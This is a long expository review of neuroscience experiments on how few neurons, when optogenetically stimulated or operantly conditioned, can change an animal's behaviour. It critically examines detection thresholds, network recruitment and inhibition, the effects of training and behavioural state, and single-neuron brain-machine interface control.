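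Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues reported a far smaller number in the same year. In mice that had learned a visual discrimination task, they identified an ensemble, a group of neurons in the visual cortex that tended to be active together during the task. Hira and Isomura report that stimulating only two neurons from the ensemble activated the rest of it and improved the mice's discrimination. Stimulating neurons unrelated to the ensemble made discrimination worse, so the improvement can't be explained as the effect of just any extra activity in the visual cortex.

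Stimulating the two neurons affected behaviour through *pattern completion*, in which activity in part of a group spreads to the whole group. This can happen if neurons in the group excite one another more strongly than they excite neurons outside it. For example, suppose 20 neurons are all connected to each other, and each fires when it receives input from at least two active members. Stimulating any two would make the other 18 fire, while stimulating only one would make no others fire.

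Carrillo-Reid's group had earlier created such an ensemble artificially by repeatedly scanning a laser over a patch of visual cortex, which activated all the opsin-bearing neurons in view. The neurons then behaved as an ensemble for days, and stimulating a single one could reactivate the group. So when stimulating two neurons changes an animal's behaviour, two is the number needed to start the activity, and the number that go on to influence the animal may be much larger. This does not show how far other experiments depend on such recruitment.

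### From 200 neurons to five

Dalgleish and colleagues tested how a mouse's response changes as the number of active neurons falls, working in the upper layers of the barrel cortex. The mouse first had to refrain from licking for a variable period. Then, without a warning signal, the researchers either stimulated neurons or, on catch trials, did nothing. The mouse received a drop of sucrose if it licked after stimulation, but was neither rewarded nor punished for licking on a catch trial.

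In the first of three training phases, the team lit the barrel cortex from above with an LED, which activated many neurons at once. They started at 10 milliwatts and at first delivered the sucrose half a second after the light came on, whether or not the mouse licked. Within 20 to 100 trials, the mice began to lick before the reward arrived. The team then stopped the free rewards and dimmed the LED over several days. At 0.02 milliwatts, the dimmest setting, the mice still licked on 51% of trials, compared with 12% of catch trials.

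In the second phase, the team mixed LED trials with holographic stimulation of 200 neurons, and later 100. They chose neurons that clearly contained the opsin, regardless of what those neurons normally responded to. The mice usually detected the new stimulation within one session. By the last session of this phase, they licked on 99% of LED trials, 88% of trials with 200 targets and 11% of catch trials.

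In the third phase, the team stopped using the LED and varied the number of targeted neurons from trial to trial, using 200, 100, 75, 50, 25, 10 or 5. They used the calcium signal to check which targets had responded. On average, the number of activated neurons was 0.46 times the number of targets, so targeting 200 neurons activated about 92. All their thresholds refer to activated neurons, not targeted ones. To activate 14, they had to target about 30.

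The mice licked more often as the number of activated neurons rose, along an S-shaped curve that climbed steeply and then levelled off. The team fitted a curve to each of 11 sessions from six mice, and another to all the data together:

| Point on the curve | Average of the session curves | Pooled data (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% of the way up | 14.2 neurons | 9.9 (6.1–12.8) |
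| 50% | 21.8 neurons | 21.1 (17.9–23.9) |
| 90% | 37.0 neurons | 45.1 (37.3–63.5) |

The pooled curve is less steep because it combines sessions with different thresholds. Within a session, each additional stimulated neuron near the midpoint raised the chance of a lick by about five percentage points.

The well-known figure of 14 neurons is the 10% point on a curve that runs from the mouse's false-alarm rate to its best performance. Stimulating 14 neurons therefore produces only a tenth of the possible improvement. With the second phase's rates of 11% and 88%, the mouse would lick on about 19% of trials. About 22 neurons would bring licking to 50%, and 37 to about 80%. So 14 neurons are enough to make a lick somewhat more likely, but triggering one reliably takes closer to 40.

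The result also doesn't show that stimulating fewer than 14 neurons has no effect. The experiment tested each number of targets on about 29 trials per session, too few to detect the five-point increase that Houweling and Brecht found with one neuron. The two experiments' results appear to differ by an order of magnitude partly because the experiments define success differently. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest that they also differ because the single-cell studies used rats, stimulated mostly layer 5, and found the strongest effects with fast-spiking cells.

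The comparison with Huber's 60 neurons has similar complications. Dalgleish and colleagues estimate that their laser triggered about ten spikes in each neuron, twice as many as Huber's light did, so their threshold was about 140 spikes compared with Huber's 300. Their neurons were also packed into a block of tissue half a millimetre across and a tenth of a millimetre deep, whereas Huber's may have been scattered across the sensory cortex.

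The reviewers of Dalgleish and colleagues, whose comments *eLife* published with the paper, warned that the calcium signal can miss small increases in firing. Some of the targets classed as unresponsive may therefore have fired a few spikes. If all of them did, the threshold would be nearer 30 neurons than 14. The reviewers also noted that stronger or longer stimulation might make seven neurons detectable, although this protocol needed more.

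Practice lowered the threshold. Across 19 mice tested with small groups of neurons, the detection rate rose from 17% in one session to 28% in the next. It rose by 12 percentage points in the 14 mice that had the same 30 neurons stimulated each time, and by 9 points in the five mice whose neurons changed. Dalgleish and colleagues conclude that the learning carried over to new neurons. Because the second group was so small, however, that three-point difference is uncertain by nearly 20 points either way. Detection can improve even when the neurons change, but practising with the same ones could still give a sizeable advantage.

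Stimulation also raised the proportion of untargeted neurons in the surrounding cortex whose activity fell, from 3.3% on catch trials to 3.8% on stimulation trials, and this proportion grew with the number of activated targets. The paper's counts imply that the microscope covered roughly 2,700 neurons per session, so about 15 more cells were suppressed. Across all neurons, including the targets, the ratio of activated to suppressed cells stayed close to its normal value, at 1.30 with stimulation and 1.24 without.

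The total number of spikes can still rise despite this balance in the number of cells. If a suppressed neuron normally fires twice a second, it can lose at most one spike in half a second, while each stimulated neuron gains about ten. A readout that adds up spikes could therefore still detect the stimulation.

### Did the training create the threshold?

In most of the detection experiments, the animals had first learned to report artificial stimulation. Houweling and Brecht's rats and Voigt's started with microstimulation of the same area, and Dalgleish's mice spent days responding to an LED that activated far more neurons than any later test. Because the animals earned sucrose for noticing unusual activity in barrel cortex, they had a strong incentive to become sensitive to small disturbances there. The threshold therefore measures how weak a cue an animal can learn to use, not how many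 neurons it normally relies on.

The reviewers of Dalgleish and colleagues pressed this point, describing the result as a learned behaviour that bulk activation had established and a few neurons could then evoke. The submitted manuscript's title was about how many neurons are sufficient "to generate a percept", and the reviewers objected that nobody had compared the stimulated activity with the activity that a real touch evokes. They proposed a title about detecting "direct cortical photostimulation" instead. The published title contains the phrase "perception of cortical activity", which is still open to the same objection.

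There is independent evidence that such training changes how an animal uses a brain area. Amy Ni and John Maunsell trained monkeys to detect microstimulation of the primary visual cortex. As *Playing the electric light orchestra* recounts, the monkeys became worse at detecting visual stimuli, then regained their sensitivity after retraining with visual stimuli. The change might have occurred in the visual cortex or in its connections to the areas that receive its signals.

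Training may also have changed the connections among the stimulated neurons. The LED repeatedly activated all the opsin-bearing cells together, much as Carrillo-Reid's laser did when it created an artificial ensemble. If the cells became linked, stimulating a few of them later might have activated others, and new targets would have worked as well as old ones because all of them had been trained with the LED. Dalgleish and colleagues accept that this could have contributed. Reward can also change neurons quickly. Hira and Isomura describe their earlier experiment, in which they stimulated about 5% of the neurons in mouse motor cortex just before giving water. Within 15 minutes, those neurons had become more active even without stimulation, but their activity fell when the water came before the stimulation.

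A simulation suggests that a small amount of learning in the readout might be enough to detect the stimulation of a single cell. Bernardi and Lindner (2017), in *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation in large random networks of integrate-and-fire neurons*, modelled a randomly connected network of realistic size and stimulated one cell. A simple readout detected the stimulation about as often as the rats did if it gave slightly more weight to certain neurons. They treat this bias as a stand-in for the animals' training. The model shows that training could explain the single-cell results, but it doesn't establish that training is the actual explanation.

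Dalgleish and colleagues reply that in other experiments, bulk stimulation of sensory cortex could replace a touch that the animals had learned to report, with little effect on their behaviour, so the artificial activity can't be wholly alien to them. But that evidence concerns bulk stimulation, not stimulation of small, arbitrary groups of neurons. They also point out that their threshold is of the same order as the number of barrel cortex neurons that an observer needs to decode a touch. This is weaker support than it seems, because the number needed depends heavily on which neurons the observer picks.

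However, the mice took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds to respond to the laser, while mice in other studies took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to respond to a whisker touch. A touch activates neurons in several layers and pathways at once, but the laser reached only a few cells in the upper layers. Dalgleish and colleagues acknowledge that the brain may process the two differently.

The obvious test is to train mice from the start by stimulating only small groups of neurons. The reviewers asked why this would not work if mice can generalise to arbitrary patterns. Dalgleish and colleagues answer that mice given a barely noticeable cue tend to adopt a poor strategy, such as licking at the average time when a trial occurs, and are then hard to retrain. This is a reasonable practical difficulty, but the threshold in an untrained animal remains unknown.

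### Results that do not depend on an artificial cue

The training objection is weaker for experiments in which the stimulation did more than signal a reward, even though the animals were often highly trained. Salzman, Britten and Newsome's monkeys had learned to judge moving dots, but the current shifted their judgement in a direction that matched the neurons' normal role. Brecht's whisker movements required no report from the rat. Tanke and colleagues measured the detection of real touches and found that, among the excitatory cells, the most touch-sensitive deep neurons mattered most, which is hard to explain as a learned response to any odd sensation.

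The experiments in visual cortex also began with natural stimuli. Carrillo-Reid's mice had learned to discriminate images, and the stimulated neurons belonged to an ensemble active in that task. Marshel's case is less clear. Dalgleish and colleagues say his results hint that learning transferred only to neurons with the same visual preferences as the ensembles used in training. The mice had therefore learned something from the stimulation, even though the patterns copied natural activity. Unlike the transfer in barrel cortex, this transfer seems to have depended on what the neurons normally encode.

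More recently, Wu and colleagues stimulated neurons in mouse motor cortex that normally became active early in a learned movement task. Hira and Isomura report that stimulating about 20 of these neurons was enough to start the movement if the mouse was already prepared to make it, but stimulating about ten was not. Stimulating neurons that normally became active later in the task also failed to start it. The effect therefore depended on which neurons were stimulated as well as how many, which is good evidence that the laser did more than produce a sensation the mouse could notice. The count of about 20 is close to the midpoint for detection in barrel cortex, although the task and the brain area are different.

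Bounds and Adesnik stimulated between 7 and 40 neurons in mouse visual cortex while the mice tried to detect a visual stimulus. Choosing the neurons that responded most strongly to the stimulus gave no particular advantage. The effect on behaviour depended instead on how much additional activity the stimulation caused nearby. This contrasts with Tanke's result for touch-sensitive cells in the deep layers of rat barrel cortex, so it isn't yet clear whether the neurons that carry the most information generally have the most influence on behaviour. The two experiments differ in species, cortical area and number of stimulated cells, any of which could explain the disagreement.

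Experimenters can also stimulate neurons during an action, when the animal has no artificial cue to report. In *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, mice pushed and pulled with a forelimb at their own pace. The experimenters recorded neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select and control movements, and used a decoder to identify those that best distinguished pushes from pulls. On some trials, a laser stimulated either the push group or the pull group about two milliseconds after the force of a push or pull crossed a set level, and on others there was no stimulation. Stimulating either group during either action can separate an effect specific to one movement from a general urge to move. The paper concludes that these groups of neurons both specify and control actions.

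## Do the stimulated neurons act alone or by recruiting others?

Neurons in the cortex connect to thousands of others, so driving one also changes the input to many cells that the experimenter never targeted. In Carrillo-Reid's mice, stimulating two neurons set off the rest of an ensemble. When 14 or 20 stimulated neurons change what an animal does, they may act directly on the cells that receive that brain region's output, or mostly through other cells. If they act mostly through other cells, the number of stimulated neurons is a poor guide to how many neurons cause the behaviour.

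### How far the activity spreads

It is hard to tell which cells microstimulation drives directly. In 2009, Mark Histed, Vincent Bonin and Clay Reid passed weak currents through an electrode in visual cortex while watching the neurons through a two-photon microscope. The currents activated a sparse scatter of cells, some of them millimetres away, rather than a compact ball around the electrode tip, probably because the current also excites fibres running past the tip.

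Pipettes and holograms make the stimulated neurons easier to identify, which leaves the question of how many others they recruit. Dalgleish and colleagues collect the main estimates. In 2010, Michael London's group estimated that one extra spike in a layer 5 neuron recruits about 28 of the neurons that cell connects to. In 2012, Alex Kwan and Yang Dan strongly stimulated single excitatory neurons in the upper layers, and about 2% of nearby excitatory neurons and about 30% of nearby inhibitory neurons responded. In a patch with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, a typical ratio for cortex, that would be 16 excitatory and 60 inhibitory neurons.

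Whether the activity then grows or dies away depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition. Suppose an experimenter adds D spikes, and each spike leads on average to g further spikes in other cells, where any spikes that inhibition prevents count as negative. Those further spikes have the same effect in turn, so the total change is

T = D + gD + g²D + … = D / (1 − g)

as long as g lies between −1 and 1. If g is 0.5, then 100 driven spikes become 200. If g is −0.5, the network ends up with only 67 more spikes than before. With g at 28 there is no finite total, since each driven spike would lead to more than 20,000 others after three steps. Healthy cortex doesn't explode like this, so inhibition must cancel nearly everything that the 28 recruited neurons would otherwise set off.

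London's and Kwan's figures come from anaesthetised animals, and anaesthesia changes how the cortex responds. In Dalgleish's awake mice, suppression of the surrounding cells grew with the number of stimulated neurons, which suggests g was negative there.

The effects also reach other areas. Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, stimulated different groups of 3 to 20 neurons in one visual area of the mouse cortex while recording from several others. They then trained a decoder to identify which group they had stimulated. Using only neurons outside the stimulated area, the decoder was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stimulating a few neurons can therefore change activity in other visual areas in a way that depends on which neurons are stimulated. However, the effect is weak, and the result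 rests on four sessions in two mice.

### When stimulation quiets the neighbours

Oldenburg, Handy and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Holographic activation of neural ensembles* that two experiments on mouse visual cortex seemed to disagree about whether the local network amplifies a small disturbance. Marshel's group had driven behaviour by stimulating 20 neurons (Hira and Isomura give a higher number for the same work), which suggested strong amplification. Marshel (2019) also reported that the activity following stimulation resembled the natural response to an image and predicted the correct behaviour. But when Selmaan Chettih and Christopher Harvey stimulated one neuron at a time while mice viewed images, neurons with similar preferences tended to suppress each other.

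Chettih and Harvey's result was surprising because of how the visual cortex is wired. Many of its neurons have a preferred orientation, the angle at which a line or edge excites them most. Excitatory neurons that share a preferred orientation are especially likely to connect to one another, so one would expect them to raise each other's activity. The effect of one neuron on another was too small to measure reliably for individual pairs, so Chettih and Harvey averaged over about 10,000 pairs. They measured *influence*, the change in one neuron's activity when the laser stimulates another, scaled by how much that activity normally varies.

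In *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024) stimulated neurons in groups of ten rather than one at a time. They tested 160 different groups of excitatory neurons in 13 mice that were looking at a blank grey screen. On average, the activity of the untargeted neurons fell. About 2.3% of them became significantly more active and 5.6% significantly less active. In one patch where the team recorded 638 untargeted neurons, those percentages would amount to about 15 and 36 cells, so stimulating ten neurons would change the activity of about 50 others.

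The effect on a neighbouring neuron depended mainly on its distance from the stimulated cells. Untargeted cells within 30 micrometres of a stimulated neuron tended to become more active, while those 50 to 150 micrometres away became less active. Stray laser light can't easily explain the nearby activation, because neurons without the opsin responded in the same way. Ten neurons packed closely together suppressed the surrounding cells more than ten that were spread out. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that a packed group sends several inputs to the same inhibitory neurons, which then respond strongly and quiet many cells.

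They also divided about 100 laser pulses among 3, 10 or 33 neurons. The average suppression did not differ significantly between the three group sizes, whereas adding more pulses to a group of fixed size increased it. Average suppression therefore depends more on the total number of added spikes than on the number of neurons that fire them. But results varied three times as much between groups of three as between groups of 33. If behaviour depends on the network's response, the behavioural effects of stimulation should vary widely from one very small group to another, which fits the large differences between cells in Houweling and Brecht's experiment.

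Oldenburg's groups and Chettih and Harvey's single neurons both mostly suppressed the surrounding network, so their results conflict less than they appear to. It was still unclear why larger groups could strengthen the representation of their own preferred orientation when single neurons weakened it. Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, tested whether group size explains the difference. They stimulated more than 1,000 groups in 15 mice, each containing between 1 and 100 neurons with the same preferred orientation. Before stimulation, they trained a decoder to infer the orientation of real images from the animal's neural activity. They then applied it to the activity during stimulation, excluding the stimulated neurons and any others the light might have reached.

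When the laser drove one or two neurons, the decoder became less likely to output their preferred orientation, but with 10 to 100 neurons it became more likely. The screen was blank throughout, so the reversal doesn't require an image. Group size therefore seems to explain the conflict better than Chettih and Harvey's use of visual stimuli, although the study is a preprint and the outcome varied a good deal between groups of the same size.

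Ogando and colleagues trace the suppression to inhibitory neurons that produce the hormone somatostatin. These cells have preferred orientations. Excitatory neurons most strongly activate the somatostatin cells that share their preference, and those cells in turn suppress excitatory neurons with the same preference. Stimulating one or two cells may therefore mainly suppress similar neurons. Stimulating a large group also excites similar neurons directly and activates somatostatin cells of every preference, which makes the inhibition less selective. This would explain the reversal, although the preprint has more direct evidence for each of these connections than for how the balance between them shifts.

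Even the large groups lowered average activity around them. Suppose that the untargeted neurons preferring vertical lines fire 100 spikes in total, and those preferring horizontal lines also fire 100. Stimulating a separate group of vertical-preferring neurons might reduce these counts to 95 and 80. Total activity falls from 200 to 175, but the vertical neurons now fire 15 more spikes than the horizontal ones, so a decoder that compares the two will output "vertical". Stimulation can therefore suppress a network overall while amplifying a pattern within it. The animal's behaviour will depend on whether later stages respond to the total or to the difference.

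*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* describes stimulating neurons that respond to illusory contours, which are edges that a viewer perceives where the image contains none. Other neurons that respond to the same images quickly became active, and a slower suppression of different neurons followed. Averaging the activity over the whole period would have hidden the brief recruitment.

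### Do the most informative neurons have the most influence?

If later stages calculate a weighted sum of activity in an area, stimulation changes that sum by

Δy = w₁Δr₁ + w₂Δr₂ + … + w_NΔr_N

where Δr is the change in a neuron's firing and w is its weight. The sum includes every neuron, whether or not the laser drove it. If all the weights are equal, Δy depends only on the net change in activity across the network. If the most informative neurons have larger weights, driving them directly should change behaviour more than driving others equally hard.

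In *Network influence determines the impact of cortical ensembles on stimulus detection* (2024; published in *Neuron* in 2025), Bounds and Adesnik used the detection experiment described earlier to compare groups of the neurons most sensitive to the visual stimulus with random groups. The sensitive groups did not affect behaviour more than the random ones. The main predictor of a group's effect on behaviour was its effect on network activity.

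A plain sum of spikes across the network would produce this result. Suppose the laser adds ten spikes to each of 20 neurons, 200 in total. If stimulating one group of 20 makes the rest of the network lose 150 spikes, the sum rises by 50. If stimulating a second group makes the rest lose only 50, the sum rises by 150. The second group should then affect behaviour three times as much, even if the first contains all the most informative neurons.

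Bounds and Adesnik also compared the performance of the mice with models that decoded the recorded activity in different ways. They concluded that the mice used something close to an unweighted sum of that activity. In a 2025 conference abstract, they acknowledge that either a weighted or an unweighted sum could support detection, and that giving more weight to the sensitive neurons would work better. They suggest that an unweighted sum may help an animal generalise, presumably because it doesn't have to learn new weights for each new stimulus.

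The comparison between stimulating sensitive and random neurons is good evidence against the idea that a few informative neurons control detection in this area. It is an intervention, because the experimenters chose which neurons to stimulate. The link between detection and network activity is weaker evidence, because they could only measure the network's response, not set it. A mouse that is more alert one day might have a more responsive network and also detect more stimuli, without one causing the other.

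The result may also be specific to detection. An unweighted sum of neural activity can indicate that something has appeared, but it can't distinguish a vertical line from a horizontal one if both raise total activity by the same amount. Discriminating between them requires a readout that treats the neurons responding to each line differently. Which neurons are stimulated should therefore matter more in discrimination tasks such as Carrillo-Reid's, where stimulating the wrong neurons made performance worse.

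*A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited* (Gauld, Packer and colleagues, 2024) complicates that prediction. The researchers trained mice to report whether the whiskers on the left or the right had moved more. In each session, they chose two groups of 30 neurons in the barrel cortex on one side of the brain. One group responded more to touches on the opposite side of the face, and the other responded more to touches on the same side. About 19 of the 30 neurons in each group responded to laser stimulation.

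On average, stimulating either group did not change the animals' choices. With evenly matched touches, the mice reported the whisker on the opposite side on 56% of trials without stimulation, 56% when one group was stimulated and 58% when the other was. But the more neurons the laser activated in a session, the more the choices shifted towards that whisker. The correlation was 0.3, so the number of activated neurons accounted for about 9% of the variation in the shift.

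The number of activated neurons with no reliable response to touch or movement during the task predicted the shift. The preferences of the stimulated groups did not, and neither did the number of activated neurons that encoded touch on either side. Neurons that normally take no visible part in the task can therefore influence its outcome if an experimenter makes them fire. Influence on behaviour is again distinct from encoding, although these neurons may well encode something the task didn't involve.

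The evidence that touch-coding neurons have no special influence is weaker, because Gauld and colleagues found few neurons that responded strongly to both touch and the laser. Most of the cells they activated were silent, so any effect of the rest was hard to detect. Tanke's experiment, in which the most touch-sensitive deep neurons had an unusually large effect, therefore remains a plausible exception to simple summation.

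Gauld and colleagues also found that about 12 untargeted neurons became more active and 20 less active when the laser and the touch coincided. Neither number predicted the animals' choices in an analysis that included the number of activated targets. This seems to suggest that the stimulated neurons act on their own, contrary to Bounds and Adesnik. But the microscope covered only a few hundred cells in the upper layers of one area, so the counts would not include neurons recruited in deeper layers or elsewhere. Abdeladim's recordings show that small groups of neurons do affect other areas.

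### The same neurons in a different state

In Gauld's experiment, the same laser pulse added far fewer spikes to the silent neurons when the whiskers moved at the same time. The touch activated inhibitory cells, which suppressed the silent neurons more than the neurons that encoded the stronger, opposite-side touch. The stimulus can therefore change a small group's effect even before the group's activity spreads to other cells.

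*The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* (Russell, Fişek and colleagues, 2024) tested how the stimulus and the animal's state affect the outcome of stimulation. Mice licked for water when a small patch of moving stripes appeared. The contrast in brightness between the light and dark stripes varied from 1% to 100%. On half of the trials with stripes, a laser stimulated about 20 neurons whose preferred orientation matched that of the stripes. The mice received no reward for responding to the laser alone, so they were not trained to treat it as a cue.

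The team judged a mouse's engagement from its pupil size and how synchronously its neurons fired. Detection was better when pupils were wide and firing was less synchronised. The team split each session's trials into a more engaged half and a less engaged half, and analysed 28 sessions from 12 mice.

In the half of trials when the mice were more engaged, stimulating the 20 neurons helped them detect stripes at 2% contrast but hindered them at 10%. In the less engaged half, stimulating the same neurons had no reliable effect, although the mice still performed the task well. A modest drop in engagement was enough to remove the effect.

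In the recordings, stimulation suppressed other neurons with the same preferred orientation more strongly as the contrast rose, which may explain why the effect reversed. When the stripes were faint, these neurons had little activity to suppress, so the added spikes could strengthen a weak signal. Many of them were already active when the stripes were clear, and the loss in their firing may have outweighed the gain in the 20 stimulated cells. Russell and colleagues found that the suppression varied with the change in behaviour, but they did not block the suppression to see whether the effect on behaviour disappeared.

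In the preprint *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making* (2026), Ioffe, Thiberge and colleagues examined how much neurons' influence on one another changes while an animal makes a decision. Mice ran along a virtual corridor where towers appeared on one side, then turned towards that side for a reward. The team recorded from retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation. In each session they stimulated 45 chosen neurons one at a time, each at a fixed moment in the run. In some sessions they later stimulated the same neurons while the screen was dark.

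When the screen was dark, stimulating a neuron tended to suppress cells more than about 150 micrometres away. This suppression disappeared during the task. The shift towards excitation peaked about 1.8 seconds into the run, near the end of the stretch with towers, and had faded by the time the mouse turned. Its time course also depended on which way the mouse was about to turn.

A general rise in alertness would not easily produce this pattern, since the mouse was performing the task throughout the run. The stimulated neurons responded equally well to the laser at different times, so Ioffe and colleagues conclude that the effective connections between cells had changed. But inhibitory neurons had no opsin in this experiment, so they might have become less responsive without the laser test showing it.

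The shift in influence was small, peaking at about 0.04 of a typical neuron's normal variation, compared with 0.48 for the stimulated neuron's own response. Ioffe and colleagues measured how neurons affect one another, so their result doesn't show that a single neuron can change a choice. But it suggests that the quantity g in the earlier calculation can vary within seconds, so the number of neurons needed to change a behaviour could differ between two moments of the same trial.

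### Adding to an action already under way

If the effect of a few neurons depends on what the brain is doing, experimenters can learn more by choosing when to stimulate them. The push-and-pull experiment in *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, a December 2025 preprint, is an example. Mice pushed or pulled on a fixed joystick, using much the same muscles in slightly different combinations. The laser stimulated push and pull groups of only 4 to 11 neurons each, averaging 6.7 over 21 sessions.

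Stimulating the pull group during a pull made the mouse pull harder, and stimulating the push group during a push made it push harder. Stimulating the group that did not match the action did not increase its force. Because the two groups in a session were the same size, this comparison is a better control than trials without a laser. It rules out that any burst of activity in the striatum would have strengthened the movement.

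Here the neurons' usual role clearly mattered, unlike in Bounds and Adesnik's detection task. The difference makes sense if the readout in the striatum has to distinguish two actions, which it could not do by simply adding the push and pull groups together. The laser also increased force in both main types of striatal neuron, D1 cells, which are traditionally thought to promote movement, and D2 cells, which are traditionally thought to suppress it.

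The claim that these neurons "specify" the action goes further than the stimulation results. Driving the pull group during a push did not turn the push into a pull. The mouse had started each movement itself, and the laser added force only to the action already under way. The recordings show that the groups encode which action the mouse is performing, and the stimulation shows that they can strengthen it. Neither shows that six or seven neurons can select the action or produce its pattern of muscle activity.

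Shifting the surrounding activity in the right direction does not always change behaviour. Zhang, Dzialecka and colleagues (2025), in *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior*, trained mice to lick one of two spouts depending on whether their whiskers touched rough or smooth sandpaper. While the mouse was still feeling the sandpaper, a decoder used activity in its barrel cortex to predict whether the mouse would choose correctly. The laser stimulated neurons associated with the correct answer on half of the trials where the decoder predicted a mistake, and neurons associated with the wrong answer on some trials where it predicted a correct choice.

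The stimulation shifted the population's activity in different directions, depending on what that activity had been beforehand, but the choices of the seven mice did not detectably change. The laser may have come too late, about a second and a half after the sandpaper first touched the whiskers. In Gauld's task, suppressing the barrel cortex no longer altered choices if it began 100 milliseconds after the touch. In Zhang's mice, the information may already have reached other areas before the stimulation began. The decoder may also have relied on activity that accompanies a choice without causing it.

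These experiments therefore support only a narrow kind of sufficiency. A few neurons can change behaviour by slightly changing the activity of a larger network, provided that the network is in a state where a small change makes a difference. The smallest number of neurons that works is a measure of how sensitive the network is at that moment, not of how many neurons carry out the behaviour. Stimulating the same number a second later may have no effect.

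## What does it show when a few neurons control a cursor or a robot?

An animal using a brain-machine interface makes its own neurons fire, unlike in a stimulation experiment. In one of the simplest versions, monkeys moved a cursor along a line by controlling the firing of a single neuron (Moritz and Fetz, 2011, *Volitional control of single cortical neurons in a brain–machine interface*).

An electrode beside the neuron recorded its spikes. A computer averaged the intervals between spikes over half a second and converted the result into a cursor position on a screen, so faster firing moved the cursor towards one side. This conversion rule is called the decoder. The monkey saw the cursor and a target that required either a high or a low firing rate. If the monkey kept the rate within the target's range for one second, it earned a reward, and a new target appeared shortly afterwards. The monkey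 got better at hitting the targets with practice.

Experimenters build the decoder that links the neuron to the cursor, so the neuron is guaranteed to pass all three tests of control. Faster firing is sufficient to move the cursor. The neuron is necessary because the computer uses no other signal, and its firing encodes the cursor's position exactly because the computer calculates the position from it. A thermometer connected in the neuron's place would pass the same tests, so passing them reveals nothing about the brain. The open question is whether the brain learns to change that neuron's firing more or less alone or has to change the activity of many other cells as well.

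### Rewarding one neuron

Decades before the cursor experiment, Eberhard Fetz showed that operant conditioning, which makes a response more frequent by rewarding it, could change a single neuron's firing. In *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969), monkeys received a food pellet when one neuron in the precentral cortex, which includes the primary motor cortex, fired at a high rate. They could usually also see or hear a signal that followed the neuron's firing rate. After several training sessions, the monkeys could raise the rates of newly found cells by 50 to 500%, which would take a neuron from 10 spikes per second to between 15 and 60.

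A monkey might control the cursor simply by moving. If a neuron normally fires when the wrist bends, the monkey can earn food by bending its wrist. Moritz and Fetz therefore recorded each cell while the monkey pushed with its wrist in eight directions against a device that measured the force. They tested 246 cells in two monkeys, using every active cell they could record clearly, whether or not it was related to the wrist. For 164 of the cells, firing did not reliably depend on the direction of the push.

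The monkeys could use these untuned cells almost as well as the tuned ones. Their peak rates were 12.0 targets a minute with untuned cells and 15.8 with tuned cells. The strength of a cell's tuning explained only 12% of the variation in performance. Wrist movements can't easily explain the control either. While using the cells, the monkeys produced only 36% as much wrist force as in the pushing task, yet the cells' firing rates varied over a wider range (21 spikes per second compared with 13). Moritz and Fetz also watched for leg and other body movements, but an observer could miss small ones.

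The monkeys' performance rose from 6.4 targets a minute at the start to a peak of 13.3, after an average of 24 minutes of practice. Part of this gain comes from comparing the first two minutes with the best two minutes of the session. If the monkeys had kept hitting targets at random at the initial rate, the best of 14 such periods would average about 9.5 a minute. That accounts for less than half of the improvement, and the task became harder as the session went on, so most of the improvement probably reflects learning.

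The same problem affects the result for practice over several days. Moritz and Fetz followed 36 cells for between two and ten days and report that performance improved substantially with 27 of them, but they compared the first day with the best later day. Even if the monkey had learned nothing, the best of three later days would beat the first day three times out of four, which is the same proportion as 27 out of 36. The average improvement of 3.5 targets a minute per day is better evidence that practice helped.

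### Does the brain single out the rewarded neuron?

A monkey could also drive one neuron by becoming more aroused, which would raise the firing of many neurons at once. To check this, Moritz and Fetz recorded a second cell alongside the controlled one in 55 cases. The correlation between the two firing rates averaged 0.04. If a general rise and fall in activity had been responsible, most pairs should have been strongly correlated. However, the average could also be near zero if some neurons fired more while others fired less, so the check doesn't show that the controlled neuron changed alone.

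Earlier recordings give mixed evidence on whether an animal can control one neuron independently of others. *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980) describes 38 experiments in which monkeys learned to control a neuron on one side of the brain while the experimenters recorded another on the opposite side. Both neurons changed their firing when the task began, but the unrewarded neuron showed no further significant change as the monkey gained control of the rewarded one. Neurons on the same side may be harder to separate. In *Synchrony between cortical neurons during operant conditioning* (1985), 84 of 125 pairs of neurons fired within a millisecond of each other more often than chance would predict. This happened even in pairs whose overall firing rates did not rise and fall together, so neurons can be closely connected even when the correlation between their rates is low.

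Arduin, Frégnac and colleagues (2013) compared the rewarded neuron with its neighbours in *"Master" neurons induced by operant conditioning in rat motor cortex*. Whenever one chosen neuron fired faster than a threshold rate, a water bottle moved towards the rat, until the rat could drink. The team trained 17 neurons this way in eight rats, and 15 of the neurons (88%) came to fire more during the trials. They also fired earlier and more strongly than the neurons around them, although the rule did not require a fast response. The team called them "master" neurons because they led the change in local activity. But firing first doesn't show that they caused their neighbours' activity, since a shared input could reach the rewarded neuron sooner.

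*Bidirectional control of a one-dimensional robotic actuator by operant conditioning* (Arduin, Frégnac and colleagues, 2014) describes a harder version, in which rats had to hold the bottle in place. Fast firing moved the bottle one way and slow firing moved it back, so the rat had to keep adjusting the neuron's rate to go on drinking. The researchers trained seven units, one at a time, in three rats. In one session, the bottle spent 66% of the trial time within reach of the rat's mouth. When the researchers cut the neuron's activity into two-second blocks, shuffled them and recalculated the bottle's path, this fell to 35%. The neuron was therefore firing at the right moments, not just at a suitable average rate. In 58 of the 88 sessions, the actual time within reach was more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

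Arduin and colleagues also calculated where the bottle would have gone if the neighbouring neurons had controlled it. The neighbours would have steered it less well, which is good evidence that learning did more than raise and lower activity throughout the area. But the chosen neurons may have been easier to control from the start, because the team had picked ones that had a wide range of firing rates and already changed their firing when the rat moved its forelimbs.

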